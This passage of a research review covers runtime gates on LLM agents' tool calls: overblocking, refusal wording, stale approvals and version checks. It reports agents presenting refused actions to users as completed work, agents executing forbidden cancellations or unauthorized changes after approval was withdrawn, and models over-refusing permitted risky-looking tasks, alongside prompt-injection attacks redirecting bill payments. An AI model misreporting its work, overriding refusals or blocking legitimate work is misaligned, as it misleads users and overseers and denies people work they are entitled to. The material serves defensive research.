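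Tool type explains why gates improve success more on airline tasks than on retail tasks, but not why Sah and colleagues saw no clear gain on airline tasks, where the tools are also permissive. The quality of the checker is a likely reason. Reddy and colleagues' gates look up the booking themselves, while a small model has to identify the relevant facts and apply the rule correctly. Yu and colleagues also found that a locally run model did significantly worse as the judge than fixed rules.

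The agent's general ability is not a sufficient explanation, since ungated success rates on the airline tasks were fairly similar, at 22.7% and 28.7% for Sah and colleagues' models and 29.6% for GPT-4o-mini. In retail, however, GLM-4-9B succeeded in only 4.9% of episodes, so even a perfect gate might not have helped much.

**The turn limit** probably mattered little. GPT-OSS-20B had 15 turns per episode and GLM-4-9B had 30. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 had no further effect. Oddly, the same model scored about 21% in the main experiment, also with 15 turns. Sah and colleagues say that the two tests aren't comparable because the simulated customers behave randomly, but the main results varied by only a few points between runs, so some other difference in the set-up seems likely.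 That difference could affect the main results as well.

The retry rule mattered even less. Only 28 episodes reached three rejections in a row, and counting all of them as failures changed no success rate by more than 0.3 points.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation is still partly judgement. Running Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate with Sah and colleagues' two models on the same airline tasks would be an inexpensive first test.

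Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier tax figures and gave the finding their lowest certainty rating. Their last search, which was not systematic, ran to 30 August 2026. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar gap between safe actions and safe outcomes. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule, but the benchmark did not test a checker that blocks actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

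Yu and colleagues used different models, rules and definitions, so their experiment is only a partial check. But their safe success rates with a gate were 47.6% and 47.8%, so blocking actions does not necessarily lead to rates below 5%.

### How the refusal message affects the next attempt

All three groups told the agent why its action had been blocked, so giving a reason does not explain their different results. The content of the message can still matter a great deal. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this with ShiftGuard, a test system for actions whose supporting facts change at the last moment.

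Four small open models proposed infrastructure actions, such as promoting a data snapshot that had passed validation. Before each action ran, something changed that made it unsafe, such as the snapshot failing a new validation. The guard blocked the action and sent the agent one of four notices. The researchers then counted how often the agent still tried to go ahead, which was never safe in these cases. They tested each notice on the same 1,839 blocked actions.

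| What the notice told the agent | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The record's version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The record's version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A precondition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Replacing the possibly outdated copy with current data reduced unsafe retries by 21.6 points. Saying that a precondition had failed, instead of only that the version had changed, reduced them by another 21.5 points. Naming the condition reduced them by another 3.6 points. The interval for that last reduction is 1.3 to 5.9 points, so the effect is probably real, but it is smaller than the 5 points that Zheng and colleagues set in advance as the smallest difference worth acting on.

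The near-equal split between the first two steps averages over models that behaved very differently. Llama-3.2-3B retried after 96.5% of blocks with the outdated copy and 86.7% with current data. Its retry rate fell to 13.3% only with a notice that a precondition had failed. For the other three models combined, current data alone cut retries from about 31% to 5%, so the other changes had little left to improve. A developer can't assume that one of these pieces of information will be enough for every model.

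The order of the steps also affects how much credit each one gets. Zheng and colleagues did not test a notice that reported a failed precondition alongside outdated data, so the value of reporting the failed precondition on its own is unknown. After their first run, they added the notice with current data and a version warning as a control, to separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of the explanation.

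For the airline customer with an economy ticket booked thirteen days ago, the most informative kind of notice would include the booking date and the fact that the 24-hour limit had passed. If the notice were only "cancellation refused", the agent would have to guess whether to correct an argument in its tool call, try again or explain the rule.

Fewer unsafe retries do not necessarily mean more completed tasks. The experiment stopped at the agent's next decision, and an agent that gave up scored the same as one that found a permitted alternative. The guard would have blocked the unsafe retries anyway, so the direct benefit is fewer wasted attempts. The models were also small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may need less explanation.

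Some systems help the agent choose a permitted action before it receives a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe one, Agent-C, which restricts the model's output while the model writes a tool call, producing a compliant call instead of a forbidden one. In tests on retail and airline tasks, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% with Agent-C, and its task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

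## How much legitimate work does a gate stop?

Overblocking, the refusal of legitimate work, is harder to detect than a violation. When a forbidden call runs, it changes the database, and researchers can inspect the change. A refused call changes nothing, so they need another way to tell whether it was legitimate.

In a simulator, researchers can run the same action with and without a guard. Zheng and colleagues replayed each proposal both ways and counted a "benign intervention" whenever the guard withheld an action that would have completed safely, for instance after a harmless change to a record. This is harder with a whole conversation, because a refusal changes everything that follows. Researchers therefore run the gate over solutions known to be correct, replay it over successful episodes, or compare success rates on harmless tasks with and without it.

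### Running the gate over correct solutions

Every airline task in τ²-bench comes with a reference solution, a list of calls that produces the correct final database. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) replayed these calls in order and checked every change against their gate. The gate refused none of the 49 changes in the task set they used, and 1 of 55 in an older version.

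That one refusal exposed a mistake in the benchmark. The old solution to task 7 cancelled a reservation that met none of the conditions for cancelling. The newer solution first upgrades the reservation to business class, which makes it eligible for cancellation, and the gate allows both steps. The benchmark's solution now uses the upgrade-then-cancel route that the first section described as either clever service or evasion.

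The gate has 16 rules for the six tools that change data. A language model compiled them from the airline policy in one call, and they gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. Zhang and colleagues had adjusted two rules after checking them against the reference solutions, removing a ban on cancelling partly flown trips and allowing swaps between airports in the same city, such as LaGuardia for JFK. Without these adjustments, the gate would have refused 4 of the 55 older changes, but still none of the 49.

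The first adjustment is debatable, because the written policy requires transferring customers to a human if they have flown part of the trip. A reference solution reflects the benchmark designers' reading of the policy, which can differ from the text.

The result also depends heavily on the compilation. When Zhang and colleagues recompiled the policy using the rule types from before the adjustments, the new rules refused 10 of the 49 correct changes and 14 of the 55. They attribute the extra refusals to stricter rules about basic economy tickets. A company would therefore need to repeat this test every time it recompiles its policy.

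Even for one fixed set of rules, 49 calls is a small test. If they were a random sample of legitimate calls, zero refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 legitimate calls without a refusal.

Each reference solution also shows only one way to complete its task. In task 32, the reference solution upgrades a basic economy reservation and then changes its flights. The live agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate refused, as the policy requires. The refused call appears in the reference solution, so an audit that ignored the order of calls would have wrongly counted the refusal as overblocking.

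### The same gate in live episodes

Zhang and colleagues then ran the 50 airline tasks live, twice each, with the open model Qwen3-235B as both agent and customer. They compared the gate with two milder uses of the same rules. The first showed the agent what the rules implied about each record but blocked nothing. The second blocked a forbidden call with a warning, but let it run if the agent repeated it.

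| Version | Success | Episodes with a wrongful change | Executed calls that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Information shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning, repeat allowed | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

A wrongful change is one that isn't in the reference solution. The gate raised success by 15 points, with an interval of 4 to 26 points, so this is consistent with the airline gains in the previous section.

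The paired runs also give an upper bound on the harm done by refusals. In 10 of the 100 pairs, the agent succeeded without the gate and failed with it. The gate refused nothing in six of those failures, so refusals can explain at most four, and some of those four may also be due to chance.

The warning lets the agent override correct refusals as well as wrong ones. The agent repeated and executed eight forbidden calls, six of them ineligible cancellations. In one case the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture".

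With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, the gate made little difference to the success rate, which was 73.0% without it and 75.5% with it. The interval for the change runs from −4.5 to 10.0 points. This agent rarely proposed calls that the rules forbid, so the gate refused only 12 calls in 200 episodes.

The same researchers found severe overblocking on PM-Bench, a simulated week of 80 steps in which an agent must carry out tasks when their cues appear. The benchmark records which tasks are due at each step, so every refusal can be marked right or wrong. One version of the gate used a language model to recognize the cues and refused any action it didn't consider due. With Qwen3.6-35B, it refused an average of 21.5 actions per run, of which 16.8 were due. The agent completed 42% of tasks on time, compared with 62% when it received the same guidance without refusals and 54% with no help.

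The airline rules check facts such as a ticket's cabin class, while the PM-Bench gate had to evaluate free text and recognized fewer than 40% of the due tasks. The PM-Bench gate was also designed to reject correct guesses about the time if the agent hadn't checked the clock. The agent could check and try again, but it still completed much less overall.

### Replaying rules over successful episodes

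Many companies won't have reference solutions for their own tasks, but they may have recordings of an agent working without a gate. Yu and colleagues applied the NOMOS rules to such recordings. For each combination of rule and tool, they counted how often the rule would have refused a call in an episode that the agent passed.

The replay caught a serious error during development of the rules for τ²-bench's telephone company. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. The rule passed every static check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The agent had made such a request in about half of its successful episodes. The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that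 restores a suspended line, so only the payment binding needed repair.

Yu and colleagues flag a rule for a given tool if it refuses at least 90% of these calls, so a rule that wrongly stopped half of all legitimate calls would not be flagged. They set the threshold below 100% because the faulty rule had let two calls through, which means they fitted it to the one error it is known to catch. None of the final airline or retail rules reached 90%. The confirmation rule for airline bookings came closest, refusing 5 of 6 calls, and would have been flagged if it had refused the sixth.

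A high refusal rate doesn't prove overblocking either, because a successful episode can contain forbidden calls and a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. In the replay, the rules refused 72% of flight changes, mostly because the agent had made a second change after a single "yes". A live agent can ask for confirmation again, and success rose in the live airline test.

The replay also provides no evidence about tools the agent never used in a successful episode, such as the one that issues compensation vouchers. Recordings of successes leave out the tasks the agent couldn't do, and a rule might block legitimate work in those tasks too.

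Someone still has to decide whether each refusal was right. Yu and colleagues first compared their compiled rules with a separate hand-written set, which agreed with all 228 airline refusals in the replay. This agreement overstated the rules' precision because both sets wrongly blocked cabin changes on basic economy bookings.

A language model given the full policy helped expose the mistake. It reviewed 109 refusals from successful airline and retail episodes and classified 57 of the refused calls as permitted. For 48 of these, the answer depends on whether one "yes" covers several changes. The gate was right to refuse another six, according to the records. The other three were false refusals of cabin upgrades, and the researchers found a fourth that the model missed because it misread the clause in the same way.

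### A formal monitor that stopped 29% of harmless runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recordings of harmless tasks through a formal monitor, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules written in logic. They used recordings of GPT-4o that are published with AgentDojo. Their five general rules require approval before certain kinds of action, such as deleting data, sending money or sharing information outside the organization. The rule for destructive actions is

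$$\square\,\forall a\,\big(\text{destructive}(a)\rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big)$$

The square means "at every point in the run" and the diamond means "at some earlier point". The formula means that no destructive action may happen unless someone approved it first.

At least one rule fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, with an interval of 22.0% to 37.8%). The rules also fired on 70.1% of successful attacks. Since AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, the monitor treated every payment as unapproved, including those the user had asked for. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have given the same results.

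The 29.3% therefore mostly reflects missing information and shouldn't be read as a general error rate for formal rules. It also comes from a replay, so it doesn't measure failed tasks. It is an average across settings with very different rates. The rules fired on 79.2% of harmless runs in the bank, where most tasks involve money, but on only 11.1% at the travel agency.

### Comparing success on harmless tasks

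The most direct way to measure lost work is to compare the agent's success rates with and without the gate when there is no attack. Yu and colleagues did this in AgentDojo's bank for NOMOS and a rival system, Progent. Progent also checks tool calls against fixed rules, but in its automatic version a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and updates them as the agent works.

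The agent was the same open model with 26 billion parameters in every case. It attempted 16 harmless tasks three times each, then the same tasks under attack in 288 runs per system.

| System | Success without attacks | Success under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.2% | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| NOMOS | 70.8% | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| Progent (automatic) | 62.5% | 52.1% | 5.6% |

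Without attacks, the agent succeeded in 38 of 48 runs with no defence, 34 with NOMOS and 30 with Progent. The 8.3-point loss with NOMOS could be chance (interval from a 20.8-point loss to a 2.1-point gain), while the interval for Progent's 16.7-point loss excludes zero (4.2 to 31.2). NOMOS's 8.3-point lead over Progent could also be chance (interval −4.2 to 25.0), so this test doesn't establish that NOMOS preserves more harmless work. Its 15.3-point lead under attack is clearer (interval 3.8 to 29.2).

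Yu and colleagues, who built one of the two systems, describe several ways in which the comparison is uneven:

- **Progent's rules.** Its public code doesn't include hand-written policies, so they could test only the automatic version. In their test, the agent's own model also wrote Progent's rules. Progent's developers reported much better results for the automatic version in their own tests, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding and a 3-point loss of success.
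- **NOMOS's policy.** AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one. Their first version required a separate confirmation, which AgentDojo's users can't give because they send only one instruction. The researchers removed this requirement after seeing it block harmless tasks, so the 70.8% does not come from tasks they had never seen.
- **Different information.** Progent works from the user's request and NOMOS from a policy document, and no rerun can remove that difference.

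A drop in success can have causes other than refusals. NOMOS refused three calls in the 48 harmless runs, and one was a refund the agent was about to send to the wrong account. The other two were legitimate payments, both in the same task. The rest of the drop came from runs in which the gate refused nothing.

### The bill that the gate refuses to pay

In that task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in "bill-december-2023.txt". The request doesn't include an account number, so the agent has to read it from the file. In an attacked run, planted text tells the agent to send money to the attacker's account instead.

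A rule based on the request can't limit who receives the payment, because the request doesn't specify an account. Three of the 16 successful attacks on Progent were in this task, and nine more were in a similar task where the user asked for a bill to be paid "like last month".

NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. The attacker's account meets neither condition, so the gate protects the user by refusing that payment. But the genuine account also appears only in the file, so the gate refuses that payment too, and the agent can't complete the task.

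The refusal isn't strictly overblocking, because the researchers' policy requires the agent to show the user any account number found only in a document instead of sending money to it. A real customer could check the number and send it back, and the rule would then allow the payment. AgentDojo's user never replies, so the benchmark counts what might be a short delay as a failed task.

The same conflict appears in AgentDojo's other settings, where success on harmless tasks fell by anywhere from 5 points, at the travel agency, to 76. When Yu and colleagues repaired the faulty "recipient" rule described earlier in the Slack tests, executed attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. They attribute nearly all of the losses across the four settings to legitimate tasks in which the agent, as in the attacks, acts on a name or address it finds by reading.

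### Authorized work that looks dangerous

A test can miss how much legitimate work a gate blocks if its permitted tasks are nothing like its forbidden ones. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 1,000 families of matched tasks. Each family has four versions that use the same tools and a similar workflow: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work.

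An agent that completes the ordinary task but refuses the risky-looking one is probably over-refusing. An agent that completes both but also carries out the forbidden task is complying unsafely. An agent that fails even the ordinary task may lack the ability to do it.

Much of the legitimate work lost in these tests was lost even without a gate. With no gate, GPT-5.5 safely handled 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Results for Qwen3.8-27B suggest that such failures are mostly refusals. It completed 37.1% of these permitted tasks, and a version modified to remove its refusals completed 90.2%, although safety on the forbidden tasks fell from 97.4% to 66.4%.

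Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent, a gate in which a language model writes a program to check the agent's tool calls.

| Agent | Permitted but risky-looking tasks completed, without → with GuardAgent | Forbidden but routine-looking tasks handled safely, without → with GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% → 18.2% | 99.5% → 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% → 36.4% | 91.2% → 98.9% |
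| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% → 26.0% | 87.2% → 94.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% → 26.8% | 83.5% → 91.9% |

With the gate, GPT-5.5 lost 10.5 points of legitimate work and gained only 0.4 points in safety. Gemini gained 7.7 points in safety and lost almost no legitimate work. Adding a gate to an agent that is already cautious does little for safety and can still block useful work.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models simulated the tools and scored the results. Human and automatic helpfulness scores differed by at most one point in 91.0% of comparisons. But the scale runs from 0 to 3 with a pass mark of 2, so a one-point difference can turn a fail into a pass.

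### How small error rates add up

If a gate wrongly refuses a share $f$ of legitimate calls, and each error is independent of the others, the share of episodes with at least one wrong refusal is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

where $n$ is the number of legitimate calls per episode. For an episode with 40 such calls, an error rate of 1% gives 33%, and a rate of 0.4% still gives 15%. A false positive rate measured on production traffic needs the same conversion if it is given per call.

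The number of checked calls matters as much as the error rate. Yu and colleagues' ungated airline agent made only 1.4 changes per episode, so a 1% error rate in a gate that checks only changes would affect at most about 1.4% of episodes. The 40-call example is closer to a long coding task in which the gate checks nearly every call.

Real errors are usually not independent, because a faulty rule refuses the same kind of call every time. In Yu and colleagues' audit, 14 of the 15 refusals of cabin-only changes came from a single task. At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer episodes but cause more wrong refusals in each. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 400 of 40,000 calls, spread over 1,000 episodes. Independent errors would affect about 331 episodes. If the refusals come in groups of ten, they affect only 40.

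Retrying is also less likely to fix clustered errors. After a random error, the same call will probably go through on the next attempt, but a faulty rule will refuse it again. A customer whose request falls under that rule may never get it completed, even if the average error rate is very low.

A wrong refusal makes a task fail only if the agent can't recover from it. If each call had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused and agents recovered from 80% of those refusals, about 33% of 40-call episodes would contain a wrong refusal, but only about 8% would fail because of one. Recovery is easy when the agent only needs to ask for a missing confirmation, but ToolGuard's losses on legitimate airline changes show that agents don't always recover.

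In Zhang and colleagues' own test environment, an agent works through a list of project steps, and the gate refuses any step that its records show as finished, cancelled or not yet ready. When the researchers deliberately corrupted these records, an average of about 0.8 errors per episode reduced success from 98% to 72%, and 1.9 errors reduced it to 41%. One unfinished step wrongly marked as finished was enough to fail the episode, because the gate would never let the agent do that step.

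The user may not find out that the gate stopped the work. In the same environment, the gate at first reported each refusal to the agent only on the next turn. By then, the agent using Qwen3.6-35B had presented 70 of 86 refused actions to the user as completed work. When the gate reported refusals in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases, and the success rate didn't change.

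## What must be rechecked when facts change before an action runs?

A gate can decide correctly and still let a wrong action through, because the facts may change after the gate reads them and before the action takes effect. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, or check-to-use gap for short. An agent opens one whenever it stops to reason or waits for a slow tool or staff approval.

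In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relies on what an earlier call read. In the Slack tasks, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the two calls, and merging them into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. An attacker could deliberately change the data between the calls, but ordinary traffic can cause the same error, for example when two workers handle the same order.

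Waiting for approval makes the gap much longer. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a live test in which one agent session read a file and queued a write for approval. Another session then saved a newer version of the file. When the older write was approved, the dispatcher rechecked the user, path, operation type and permissions. It did not compare the file's revision with the one the agent had read, so the old write replaced the newer content.

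Commercial products have had similar faults. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about faults, all since fixed, that let three agent products run something an approval did not cover. In five of the advisories, the product still relied on an approval after the facts had changed. In one case, a user approved a command that ran a script, the script's contents changed, and the product ran the new contents under the old approval.

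### One refund, five changes

Lyu and colleagues built a system called ATR to recheck pending actions, and they explain it using a refund as an example. After reading the order details and its own refund limit, an agent proposes refunding the full £80 price of an item and waits for approval. The proposal rests on five conditions: the order has arrived, the item is defective, no refund exists yet, £80 is within the agent's £100 limit, and the agent has the authority to give refunds.

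Suppose that one of these changes happens during the wait:

| Change | Effect on the conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh |
| The limit falls to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | Keep |
| Someone corrects the defect report, and the item is fine | The item is no longer defective | Replan |
| The limit falls to £50 | £80 is over the limit | Block |
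| Another worker issues the refund | A refund already exists | Block |

All five changes give a record a new version number. Lyu and colleagues call it a version conflict whenever the current version differs from the one the agent read. It is also a decision conflict if the new facts make a condition that the pending action depends on false or impossible to verify. The new name and the £90 limit cause only version conflicts.

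The four outcomes mean the following:

- Keep: run the action as proposed.
- Refresh: update details that don't affect the decision, such as the name, and then run the action.
- Replan: drop this action, but let the agent look for another way to do the task.
- Block: do not run the action, because a condition about safety, authority, policy or an irreversible effect is false or unverifiable.

If several outcomes apply at once, the most severe one takes effect. The developer decides how severe each failed condition is, and the choice isn't always obvious. With a limit of £50, for example, a shop might prefer to replan, since the agent could ask a supervisor to make the refund.

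Databases have long used a blunter method called optimistic concurrency control. A program works without locking the data, then checks just before writing whether anything it read has changed. If so, it starts again. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) applies this to agents. A central service rejects a proposal if any fact or rule it depends on has changed, and the agent redoes the work from the current state. Changes to unrelated records don't matter, but lowering the limit to £90 would still cause the service to reject the refund proposal. Salas accepts the wasted computation for the sake of safety, while ATR tries to avoid that waste.

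### How ATR decides what to recheck

ATR records what the agent read, what it decided and which action it proposed, and links the three together. Each condition has a small program that can retest it. The model's written reasoning may help a later audit, but it can't authorize an action.

When a record changes, or just before an action runs, ATR does the following:

1. It works out what changed. A notification may name the record, but ATR does not rely on notifications. Just before the action, it reads all the evidence that the action requires and compares the versions.
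2. It follows the links from the changed records to the pending actions that depend on them. A reverse index, which lists the decisions that used each record, saves it from searching everything.
3. It tests the affected conditions against the current values.
4. It takes the most severe outcome.
5. It checks whether the target system can tie the action to the values that ATR has just tested. If the evidence concerns authority, safety or an irreversible effect and the target can't do this, the outcome is block.
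6. If the outcome permits the action, ATR sends it to the target along with the version numbers of the tested values. The target carries out the action only if those versions are still current. Otherwise, ATR starts the check again.
7. It logs the outcome and the reasons.

For instance, if the limit falls to £90, ATR uses the index to find the condition about the limit. It checks whether the £80 refund is still within the limit, and since it is, ATR keeps the refund. It does not recheck the other four conditions.

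### When the safety guarantee holds

Lyu and colleagues argue that an action with a false critical condition cannot take effect through ATR if five assumptions hold:

- Complete links: every fact that could affect the action has a recorded path to it.
- Correct tests: each program tests its condition properly.
- Faithful versions: any change that could alter a condition also changes the version number.
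- Matching readings: the version number sent to the target belongs to the exact value that ATR tested.
- Indivisible enforcement: the target checks the versions and carries out the action in one step, so nothing can happen in between.

If a fact changes before the test, ATR uses the complete links to find the condition, and a correct test blocks the action. If the fact changes after the test, the version ATR sent no longer matches, so the target refuses the action.

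The guarantee covers only the facts whose versions the target checks. For example, a refund limit is often stored in a different system from the order. Lyu and colleagues tested this case by lowering the limit in the other system before attempting the refund. A target that checked only the order's version made the refund in all 100 runs, while a target that checked both versions refused it in all 100. The runs repeat a single scripted sequence, so they show that the fault can occur but not how often it does.

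Links are also easy to miss. When Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the one link that mattered in 1%, 5% or 10% of unsafe cases, ATR let through 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe cases, and nothing else in the system caught these errors. Their remedy for uncertain links is to connect a decision to every input the model received, which leads to more rechecking and does not help if the developer forgot the condition altogether.

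Santos-Grueiro found the cross-system problem in a more realistic setting. Coding agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it, but the experimenters withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read that permission. The code and its destination had not changed, so a check of only those two things passed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all 12 forbidden publications went through. When the publishing step also checked the permission, none went through, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent instead published to a test site for which it had separate permission.

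If the permission and the target belong to different services, the permission service can issue a single-use permit for one exact action, and the target uses it up as it makes the change. The permit stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the original permission. A short expiry time limits that risk but leaves less time for a slow action to finish.

### Can the agent do the rechecking?

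Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would notice when their approval to act was no longer valid. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the experimenters withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Depending on the test, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status, but nothing blocked the action.

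| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 3% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83% | 0% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77% | 0% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94% | 28% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 42% | 72% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change. Each cell covers 36 runs, except Fable's cells, which cover only the 22 to 27 runs that its provider did not refuse to answer.

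The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but most didn't check for changes themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did in 12. The "no signal" column measures what happens when a system relies on an agent that hasn't been told about a change. It doesn't measure carelessness alone, because some changes were impossible to discover without a signal.

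Ordinary task scores can miss these errors. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew approval just before the first change in three τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma made the change anyway in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's scorer counted all 12 as successes.

### What the ATR experiments measured

Lyu and colleagues ran ATR 210,000 times on refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing, and it produced the intended outcome every time. The runs repeated only 15 cases (five changes in each of three scenarios), so they are not 210,000 independent tests. The developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers. The result shows that ATR applies its rules correctly, but not that developers can find the right rules for a real business.

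Without any check, every harmful change (60% of all changes) led to an invalid action. A system that replanned after every version change made no invalid actions but threw away all 84,000 plans that were still good. A full scan, which retests every condition, made neither kind of mistake. ATR is therefore faster than the full scan but no more accurate.

The averages given earlier, 0.6 conditions tested per change against 6.0 for the full scan, come from a separate test in which the software saved its work, closed, and resumed after another program had changed the data. Three of the five kinds of change in this test concerned a condition, and each of those led to one condition being tested, so the average was 3/5, or 0.6. The average would be lower in a workplace where most changes are irrelevant.

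ATR also scales better. With 4,093 recorded reads, it took 9.3 microseconds per check, compared with 2,595.9 for the full scan. With only 13 unrelated reads, the two were close, at 8.8 and 12.1 microseconds. These timings exclude network calls, model calls, replanning, and building and saving the record of links. The largest saving is 2.6 milliseconds per check, which is hard to notice in an agent that takes seconds to produce its next step. ATR runs fewer tests, but it still reads all the required evidence before acting.

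*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) measured a related saving over a more complete process. The system reuses an earlier analysis of what an action will do, as long as the facts behind that analysis are unchanged. Reuse lowered the total cost by 3.5% in a JavaScript version and 1.8% in a Python version. In each language, the intervals for five of the 12 task groups were compatible with no saving. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but one would expect small savings when the analysis is only a small part of the work.

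### Harmful and harmless changes in pairs

Zheng and colleagues used ShiftGuard to compare three kinds of check on a real PostgreSQL database. They wrote 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role, and paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In the snapshot example from earlier, the agent proposes to promote a data snapshot that it read at version 17. If the snapshot then fails a new validation, it moves to version 18 and promotion becomes unsafe. If someone instead updates an audit field, the snapshot also moves to version 18, but promotion is still safe. If a program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, the snapshot stays at version 17.

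The global check blocks an action if anything in the system has changed since the agent's read, so it blocks all three promotions. The version check blocks the promotions after the failed validation and the audit update, because both changed the snapshot's version. The condition check tests whether the snapshot is still valid, intact, permitted and not yet promoted, so it blocks only the promotion after the failed validation. The database performs each check in the same statement as the write.

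Zheng and colleagues first ran 3,520 scripted actions for each kind of check. In each set, 1,600 actions followed a harmful change, 1,600 followed a harmless change, and 320 followed no change.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
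| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

The delay is how long the database operation takes, including the write if it happens. All four delays are too small to be a reason to prefer one check over another.

The 80% figure reflects the test's design, in which four-fifths of the harmless changes updated the record the agent was about to change. The version check blocked all of these. The figure would be much lower at a company whose records rarely receive irrelevant updates.

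Safe completion also needs careful reading because it includes about 700 attempts where the check blocked the action but the other program had already produced the right result. All three checks get credit for these attempts. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) separates safety from usefulness more clearly by reporting two rates. The invalid-commit rate is the chance that an action runs when the current facts forbid it, and valid retention is the chance that it runs when they allow it. On ShiftGuard's scripted actions, all three checks have an invalid-commit rate of zero. Valid retention is 17% for the global check (320 of 1,920), 33% for the version check (640 of 1,920) and 100% for the condition check.

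Zheng and colleagues then took 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models and replayed each one under every check. The checks ranked in the same order, with safe completion of 34.1% for the global check, 41.7% for the version check and 73.3% for the condition check. These figures describe single actions and don't include what the agent would do after a block, which depends partly on the wording of the refusal.

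A database can also lock the record so that other programs must wait. Locking gave the highest safe completion in the scripted test, at 89.8%, because most changes arrived only after the agent's write. But the lock lasted less than a millisecond. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different research group from ATR's, tested locks that agents held while they worked. Pairs of agents deadlocked, each waiting for the other, 0.81 times per trial, and running them at the same time saved almost nothing.

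### A version number from the wrong source

A version check requires a record of which version the agent read. The software can store the version number when it serves the read, or the model can include it in the proposed call. In the replay, no unsafe writes occurred when the software stored the number, but 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied it.

The fault came from models miscopying the version number. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the database accepts the write. Phi-4-mini miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The other two models in the main test, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, made no unsafe writes, so Phi-4-mini accounts for the whole 4.9%. Llama-3.2-3B, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately,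 had nearly the same rate as Phi-4-mini.

A better model would make this error less often, but there is no reason to take the risk when the software already has the correct number.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the declared conditions did not mention:

- deleting a file after another job has started to use it,
- granting a role after the approval has expired,
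- promoting a snapshot after someone has promoted a newer one,
- replacing a password or key while another replacement is in progress,
- adding workers to a job after the quota has run out.

The condition check allowed the action in all 20 trials of each hazard because it tests only the conditions its developer wrote, and Zheng and colleagues chose hazards outside that list.

The global and version checks stopped three of the five, because the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the replacement in progress all updated the record in question. Neither check detected the new file reference or the exhausted quota, which were in other tables. A version check therefore partly protects against conditions that the developer forgot, but it also blocks actions after harmless changes. As a compromise, ATR's outcome is replan or block instead of keep when a changed input is linked to the decision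 but has no precise test.

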